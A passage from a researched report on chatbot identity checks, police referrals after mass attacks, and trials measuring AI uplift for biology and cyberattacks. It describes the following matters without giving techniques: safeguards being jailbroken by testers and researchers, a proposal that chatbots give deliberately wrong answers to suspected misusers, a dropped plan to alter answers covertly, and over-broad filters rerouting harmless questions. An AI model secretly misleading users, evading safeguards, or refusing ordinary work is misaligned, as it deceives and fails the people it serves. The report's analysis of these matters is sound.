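| Referring the user to police | No known referral | Staff considered it and leaders decided against it |
| Evidence afterwards | Police had his questions within a week | Police received both accounts |

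Police got the evidence in both cases, but others may not be able to. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province has since sued and may get the records that way, because OpenAI accepts data requests from parties to civil lawsuits.

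### How a banned user came back

A person whose account is banned can try to open another. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who return after a ban for violent activity, and that it had missed this user. OpenAI said the user had evaded its safeguards.

Victims' families dispute that description. In lawsuits filed in California in April 2026, they allege that OpenAI's customer service told people with deactivated accounts that they could register again, and that "there were no safeguards to evade". Their lawyers repeated the point in a statement quoted by the Daily Tribune (2026).

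The customer service message, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, refers to the time since an account's "deletion", so OpenAI may have written it for people who had closed their own accounts rather than people it had banned for discussing violence. If so, it is weaker evidence of an invitation to return than the families suggest. It still casts doubt on how seriously OpenAI treated a ban, since a company that wanted to exclude dangerous users would have made sure they got different advice.

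In another lawsuit, a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions alleges that OpenAI once deactivated his account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but later failed to suspend his access or warn the people named in his chats. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers the case.

OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the highest-risk offenders. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that the company takes steps to detect new ones. It doesn't say how often those steps work. Users can appeal a ban.

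### Would an identity check have changed the outcome?

If OpenAI had checked identity documents for both accounts and kept a record to compare, it could have linked the second account to the banned one even if she had given a different name or email address.

OpenAI may not have needed a document to find the second account, though. Harrison Dupré infers from O'Leary's letter that this account was in the attacker's real name, because OpenAI found it once that name was public. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since the name could also have led OpenAI to some other detail that the accounts shared. If it is right and the first account was also in that name, OpenAI could have found the second by comparing the names users typed at sign-up. But different people can have the same name, and a document would help OpenAI avoid blocking everyone who shares a name with a banned user.

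The best case for an identity check here is that OpenAI could have caught her returning and closed the second account. Its reviewers might also have reconsidered their decision about the police, because someone who comes back after a ban for violent content looks more determined than someone who doesn't. But she could also have used ChatGPT while logged out, or another company's chatbot, and OpenAI would then have had less to notice.

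The decision in June 2025 is harder to blame on anonymity. Nothing in O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI didn't contact the police because it didn't know who the user was. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today, under criteria it has since loosened. The account would contain the same conversations and identifying details, so the different outcome would come from the change in criteria.

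The police had also dealt with her several times before the shooting and had apprehended her more than once under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. A referral would have added her conversations about gun violence to that history and given officers a reason to visit her again, though it is impossible to know whether it would have stopped an attack eight months later.

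An identity check would probably have achieved even less in Las Vegas. OpenAI would have learned that the man asking the questions was a decorated soldier with no criminal record.

### The lawsuits and the new threshold

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March 2026, in British Columbia's Supreme Court (Fortune, 2026). Her family and six others then sued in California. One of these complaints alleges that GPT-4o, the model the attacker used, played a crucial role (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

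In September, 30 more people, including school staff and students, sued OpenAI (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued OpenAI on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

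The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Their accounts are some evidence for the allegation, but the court has yet to test them.

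New legislation could settle when a company has to call the police. On the day British Columbia sued OpenAI, Sharma called for "strong national safeguards" for AI (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). In Illinois, Harrison Dupré writes, OpenAI was backing a bill that would shield it from liability for AI-related events in which 100 or more people are killed or injured. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with 8 dead and 27 wounded, would not have met that threshold.

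OpenAI has changed its threshold for referring users to police. It used to look for credible and imminent planning. It still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help its staff with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised Canada a direct point of contact for its police.

O'Leary says this work began "several months" before her letter, so before the shooting. She doesn't mention any review of the accounts OpenAI had already banned to see which met the looser criteria. Such a review might have caught the June 2025 account in time, and would have been possible only because OpenAI keeps some data on the users it bans.

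### Referrals later in 2026

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate it would make about 400 in half a year, well over twice the number of government requests for conversations it received in the first half of 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI published no figure for earlier quarters, so it is unclear whether the new threshold led to more referrals. OpenAI also did not disclose how many of the referrals led to an arrest.

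In a Florida case, the process worked much as OpenAI intends. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst began confiding in ChatGPT about a break-up, and by the end of the month his messages included threats to kill his former girlfriend. The automated system flagged them, reviewers read them and OpenAI told the FBI, which passed them to the county sheriff, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The sheriff's office received two months of his messages, and an officer who read them saw repeated planning, not just venting.

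Officers checked that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her directly. Police arrested him in May. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026).

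OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, but that case is less clear. A 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

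Anthropic also refers users to the police. Its automated checks flagged threats that a Florida woman had allegedly made against a sheriff's office, and a person then reviewed them, according to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The woman had been using Claude as a diary and wrote the flagged entry on 26 September, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

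Anthropic made a second report within six weeks, about a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the company has published no threshold for either decision. OpenAI has published its criteria, though users can't see how its staff apply them.

### Who else gets reported

A lower threshold sends more harmless people to the police, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 million people use ChatGPT and 100 of them are planning one. If a rule caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the others, the police would receive about 9,090 names, and about 9,000 of those people would be harmless. Even a very accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when attackers are this rare. OpenAI makes a little over 200 referrals a quarter,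 so it must be far more selective than the rule in this example.

False alarms are less damaging when police can check a threat against something outside the chat, such as the Florida analyst's messages to his victim. They can't check a diary entry this way. Police may also see only the user's side of the conversation, as investigators reportedly did in both the Florida and Brazilian cases. ChatGPT's replies could show that the user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

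People who know a company may report them may also stop confiding in its chatbot, including people the chatbot could have steered towards help. Huxiu compares this to a therapist's conflict between keeping a patient's confidence and warning a possible victim. OpenAI does not refer people to the police for threatening only themselves, which reduces the problem, but this policy doesn't help someone who wants to talk about violent thoughts and has no intention of acting on them.

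The lawsuits put pressure on OpenAI to accept more false alarms. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims by victims and witnesses over a referral that the company didn't make. Several US states have added to the pressure by subpoenaing OpenAI over its users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). People the company reports unnecessarily are in a weaker legal position, partly because US law allows a provider to disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency.

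OpenAI is also limiting what ChatGPT tells people, which doesn't require knowing who they are. In October 2026 it announced that the chatbot would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The limits apply even when the information is available elsewhere online. After Las Vegas, OpenAI had argued in its defence that the information in ChatGPT's answers was publicly available, but it now evidently accepts that a chatbot can make published information more dangerous.

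## Trials that compare chatbots with web search

An account requirement might keep someone off chatbots, but they could still use a search engine. They would lose the extra help a chatbot gives, called uplift. To measure uplift, researchers set the same tasks for two groups, one with chatbots and the web and the other with only the web. In trials with 2025 models, chatbots helped beginners a great deal with biology questions on a screen but much less with laboratory work. Those models are now out of date. AI companies consider their newer ones more dangerous and rely on safeguards to limit what the public can get from them.

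### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger of the two main biology trials, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks for four hours a day over eight weeks. The three core tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic code and used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

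An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots as well as the web and 76 to use the web alone. The chatbot group could switch between the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had the same four-hour training in using chatbots. The staff who tested the participants' samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with chatbots completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference of one person. On the individual tasks, the chatbot group did better in four cases out of five, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

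| Task | Chatbots and web | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The gap was widest in the cell-growing task, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with chatbots also finished that task about six days sooner on average.

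Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots would multiply the success rate on a typical similar task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots might lower the success rate by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

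People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A few strong participants can therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

The trial was too small to settle whether chatbots help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but someone planning misuse might still value a smaller one.

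### Questions on a screen

A February 2026 study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found a much bigger effect (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Participants answered hard biology questions and did longer computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, but they never worked in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with chatbots had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices with the web alone, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% with the web alone and a little over 17% with chatbots, or roughly three and a half times as high.

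The study used two designs. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Comparing each person's results with and without chatbots removes differences in ability between groups, but the findings depend on how those ten people worked. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. Most did only one task, either with or without chatbots.

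Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. In a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with chatbots scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices with only the web 5%. The experts could also search the web but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them, perhaps because the novices didn't always recognise good advice.

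Chatbots gave novices no advantage on one long virology task. Those with chatbots scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference too small to mean much. For this task the researchers had given both groups the most important published paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. The result is weak evidence, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If the researchers' explanation is right, much of a chatbot's value is in finding the right source, which a good librarian can also do.

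### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. They warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies, so the estimates don't show that chatbots help three times as much with digital tasks as with laboratory work.

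Bad advice from the chatbots was probably another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the Active Site participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the DNA task, in which participants chose materials and a method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original study had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and some then used those. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded.

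That is a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, far above the 16% for the whole group. Some of the people who chose badly would no doubt have failed the hands-on part too, and the 29 who chose well may simply have been more careful. Still, 31 people who had requested materials made mistakes at a stage where a better chatbot could have corrected them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

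SecureBio's scientists think the idea of a skills barrier is too reassuring. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this view, since more than half of the novices with only the web learned to grow human cells. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and materials bought for them.

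### What the trials leave out

Neither trial measured what a member of the public would get from a chatbot. Active Site used models with their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous material) turned off. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models could refuse requests, but participants used them through a research platform for work they had been recruited to do. They therefore had little reason to worry that a company would close their account or report them to the police.

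The trials also couldn't test the effect of fear of being traced. Hong and colleagues logged participants' chats and searches, but the participants had consented to the study and were paid for their time. Somebody planning a crime might avoid a chatbot that knows their name, or ask vaguer questions and get less useful answers. Uplift estimates what such a person would lose by avoiding the chatbot. It doesn't measure how many people would avoid it, which is the number an identity requirement would have to change.

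The web-only groups searched without AI summaries, which are now hard to avoid in ordinary search. Active Site blocked the summaries with a firewall, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use a Google tab that omits them. People in the United States who are kept off chatbots can still get these summaries from Google without signing in, and they can also download an open-weight model. The trials therefore probably overstate what these people would lose without chatbots.

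### Evidence on newer models

Earlier trials found that chatbots helped little, if at all. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most mild help compared with the internet, and a RAND exercise in which chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. Such trials have also been rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven AI companies, with running one, and that trial had eight to ten people per group. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that in-depth studies often don't fit companies' release schedules. Active Site's results appeared about six months after its trial ended, when the models it tested were already getting old.

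In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a result close to that of Zhang and colleagues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people using the internet alone. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site, by contrast, had found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. AISI's link doesn't prove that the chatbot made the difference, because persistent people might both ask more questions and succeed more often.

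AISI also commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, though most results on complete attacks were not statistically significant.

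The novices gained most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going. If so, AI's main effect may be to keep beginners from giving up. That matters for misuse because most people who idly consider an attack probably don't get far.

For models released in 2026, much of the public evidence comes from *system cards*, companies' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biology and chemistry. It judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to make new kinds of weapon, but was much less sure of this than it had been about earlier models. It judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, again with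 some uncertainty.

OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6, including Luna, the cheapest, as having "High" capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The "High" label triggers extra safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much better people do with the model than with a search engine. GPT-5.6 Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, is available through Duck.ai without an account, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think a model with this kind of capability always requires a known user.

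Companies have an interest in how such assessments turn out, and small trials leave them a lot of room for interpretation. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using the company's own model, Beam, and others using a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But comparing two chatbots can't show how much either adds to a web search, and Reflection acknowledged that the trial was small and that one participant's unusual result had affected it. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk.

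Even a large uplift wouldn't increase attacks proportionally. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how the risk of a human-caused outbreak would change if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that chatbots made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak. This is informed guesswork, and experts and forecasters had overestimated how many people would succeed in the original trial. But it makes sense that the risk would grow more slowly than the uplift, because an attacker needs materials, money and a motive as well as skill.

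### What refusals and filters change

Zhang and colleagues were the most pessimistic about safeguards, arguing that they hardly reduce dangerous use. They found that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards, but this figure doesn't quite support their conclusion. It comes mostly from AI tools that read participants' written comments, so a person who never mentioned safeguards would probably count as having no difficulty. Many of the tasks were also exam questions, which a model has less reason to refuse than an open request for help with a weapon.

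Aguirre and colleagues found more friction in the cyberattack trial. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those, or one in five of everyone who used AI, had to follow up at least three times. The refusals slowed people down, but the follow-ups suggest that many kept trying. A real attacker might be just as persistent, though someone using their own account would have to consider that each attempt adds to the account's record.

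Professional testers can get further, and those at AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though this is getting harder for some systems. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Protection was much weaker on some other systems and for some other subjects, and a few harmful requests got a direct answer without any trick. How much safeguards limit what a person can learn therefore depends heavily on which company's chatbot they use and what they ask about.

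Some filters now give the user a weaker model instead of a refusal. When Claude Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's top model for general use, detects a request about cyberattacks, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 may set a user back much less than switching from Claude to a search engine.

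Filters like this also catch people with harmless questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. A question about why slug bait poisons dogs could conceivably be one of them. The dog owner would probably still get a good answer, but a biologist with a difficult research problem would lose more from the switch.

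Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, since a refusal alerts people to try something else. Active Site's participants did lose time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise as wrong. But a company that deliberately misled users it suspected would also mislead the students and pet owners its filters had caught by mistake, and some of them might act on what they read. Anthropic had a milder plan to alter a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Mowshowitz recounts that it dropped the plan within 48 hours after an angry reaction. Users can now always see when the weaker model has taken over.

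To use Fable 5, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A proxy service that promises immediate deletion, as Duck.ai does, presumably could not offer the model. A person who wants to leave no lasting record may therefore have to use a weaker model, whatever they intend to ask.

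## Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the June 2026 export order

OpenAI and Anthropic let most people use their chatbots without proving who they are. They ask for a passport or driving licence mainly when someone wants weaker safeguards or when an account seems suspicious. This works reasonably well for security researchers, who can apply in advance and wait for an answer. But it didn't help in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two newest models immediately. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

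### What each check proves

Companies can identify their users in several ways, some much more intrusive than others.

| What the provider asks for | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A browser at some IP address sent the request | Who was using it |
| Email address | Someone can read mail sent there | Who that is, and how many other addresses they have |
| Phone number | Someone can receive texts on it | Who that is, unless the phone company knows |
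| Card payment | A bank approved the charge | Whether the user is the cardholder |
| Organisation check | A registered business exists and someone applied on its behalf | Which employee writes a given prompt |
| Document and live selfie | A face matched the photo on an apparently genuine document | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Vetted access | The applicant appears to do work that justifies the access | What they will do with it |

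The woman with the dog can get her answer about slug bait without going past the first row. If she shows a passport, the chatbot company has her confirmed name on record.

A document check establishes only who was in front of the camera that day. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this step, which ties a real person to an account, from the protection of later logins. To protect those logins, OpenAI requires some users to sign in with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret that is very hard to copy. The key makes an account difficult to steal, but the owner can still lend the account to a friend or type in the friend's questions.

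No document reveals what someone intends, and the Las Vegas attacker would presumably have passed a check with his own driving licence.

### OpenAI's checks on developers and adults

OpenAI's organisation check began with developers, who build their own services on its models. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, which unlocked its advanced models on the developer platform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). To verify an organisation, an individual had to present a government ID from a supported country, and could not use the same ID to verify several organisations at once.

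In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the analyst firm Forrester guessed that OpenAI required verification to block developers in hostile countries, protect its models from intellectual-property theft, and match real identities to dangerous prompts that get past the safeguards. Only the last reason has much to do with people looking up dangerous information.

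By October 2026 OpenAI had split its original check in two. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check, which uses the organisation's legal name, address and official records, and an identity check, which uses a physical document and sometimes a selfie. Some products require one, some the other and some both. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. This rule should make it harder for a banned user to return to services that require verification, but opening an ordinary ChatGPT account doesn't require a document.

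OpenAI does occasionally ask ordinary users for a government ID, to establish that they are eligible to use its services. It makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Adults may also have to prove their age. In September 2025, after several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those it judged to be minors. OpenAI said it might ask for ID in some cases, which it called "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026, with an appeal process for adults misclassified as minors. Adults who don't want to send a document can presumably keep using the teenagers' version, which won't discuss suicide even in fiction.

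### Anthropic and Persona

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used the company Persona to check the identity of some Claude users. OpenAI also uses Persona for its security researchers, so one contractor handles documents for both companies.

During an identity check, a Claude user shows Persona a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when someone wants certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. These categories are too broad for users to predict whether they will face a check.

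Persona collects the document and selfie and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep the images, and Anthropic staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train its models on them, and that it shares them outside this arrangement only when valid legal process requires it.

In June 2026 Anthropic promised that identity data would stay between the user, Persona and itself. By August it had replaced Persona in that promise with unnamed "fraud prevention partners". The change may only reflect the addition of business checks, but users can no longer tell from the promise how many companies could receive their passport photo.

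Anthropic can also ban an account after its owner passes an identity check. The reasons it listed in June included repeated violations of its rules, being under 18, and having created the account in a country where Claude isn't available.

Anthropic put these checks into a new privacy policy for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. Business customers and developers have separate terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the policy adds a category called "Verification Data", for information that confirms a user's age or identity. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, according to its opening lines, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. That was four days before the export order of 12 June, so the policy does not appear to be a response to it. The policy has been in force since 8 July. The advertising trade site PPC Land gives the same dates for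 publication and entry into force.

How many people have to show a document is less clear. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the policy affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. He presented the check as a way for them to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Without it, they might lose their accounts. Anthropic's help page lists three occasions for a check, which cover more than Aciman described, so the company has left itself room to check more people later.

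Checking even a small subset of Claude's users could involve many people. Anthropic has said it has hundreds of millions of customers. If it checked one in a thousand of 200 million people, Persona would receive 200,000 documents. Under the policy, Persona may also receive a template of each person's facial geometry, a set of measurements that a computer can use to recognise the face again. If the template is stolen, the person can't replace their face as they would a passport.

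### Vetted access for security and biology

Some users want to be checked because it gives them access to a more useful model. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is only for vetted users, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A hospital's security team may need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in its software, but Fable might block the question because an attacker would ask it too.

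Policy researchers have proposed handling such questions with "differential access". The company decides how dangerous an ability is and how far it trusts each group of users, then gives defenders more access than the public. For moderately dangerous abilities, the researchers suggest strong "know your customer" checks and fine-grained controls on what each customer can do. For the most dangerous, a company would refuse access to almost everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar schemes for cybersecurity. OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak, and Anthropic describes its own in *Cyber Verification Program*.

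| Company and tier | Who can apply | What applicants need | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised security models, for authorised test attacks |
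| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check and a description of their work | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of their testing work, and staff background checks | Fewer blocks on authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Work on systems such as power grids |

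For the upper tiers, an applicant's record matters more than a passport. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence from sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for these tiers.

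Under Daybreak Blue, a researcher who passes OpenAI's identity check gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red approval. People can also use GPT-6 Luna without an account through Duck.ai, so the identity check changes what Luna will help with but not who can use it.

Anthropic has nevertheless used vetting to widen access to Mythos. In April 2026 it gave the first version to a small group of organisations that secure important software. An expansion in June brought the total to about 200 organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*. Since October, independent researchers with a paid plan have been able to apply for Defense Access, which covers Mythos 5.1 and later. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Researchers in biology and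 medicine can apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetted users generally give up the privacy of their conversations as well as their anonymity. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos by default, but lets some organisations keep an existing exemption. OpenAI doesn't grant exemptions from retention as part of Daybreak, and it forbids customers from sharing their access with outsiders.

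Anthropic has also found a way to share some of Mythos's abilities with people it hasn't vetted individually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a list of suggested repairs. Because the customer never writes a prompt, Anthropic has less need to know who they are. This would suit a hospital that just wants its software fixed, though not a researcher who needs to ask follow-up questions.

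### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

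The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw, as a demonstration. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that was also available from a cheaper chatbot.

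The Commerce Department used export law, which normally governs sales of goods such as chips and weapons technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view of remote software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government didn't publish its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

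On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests.

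### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

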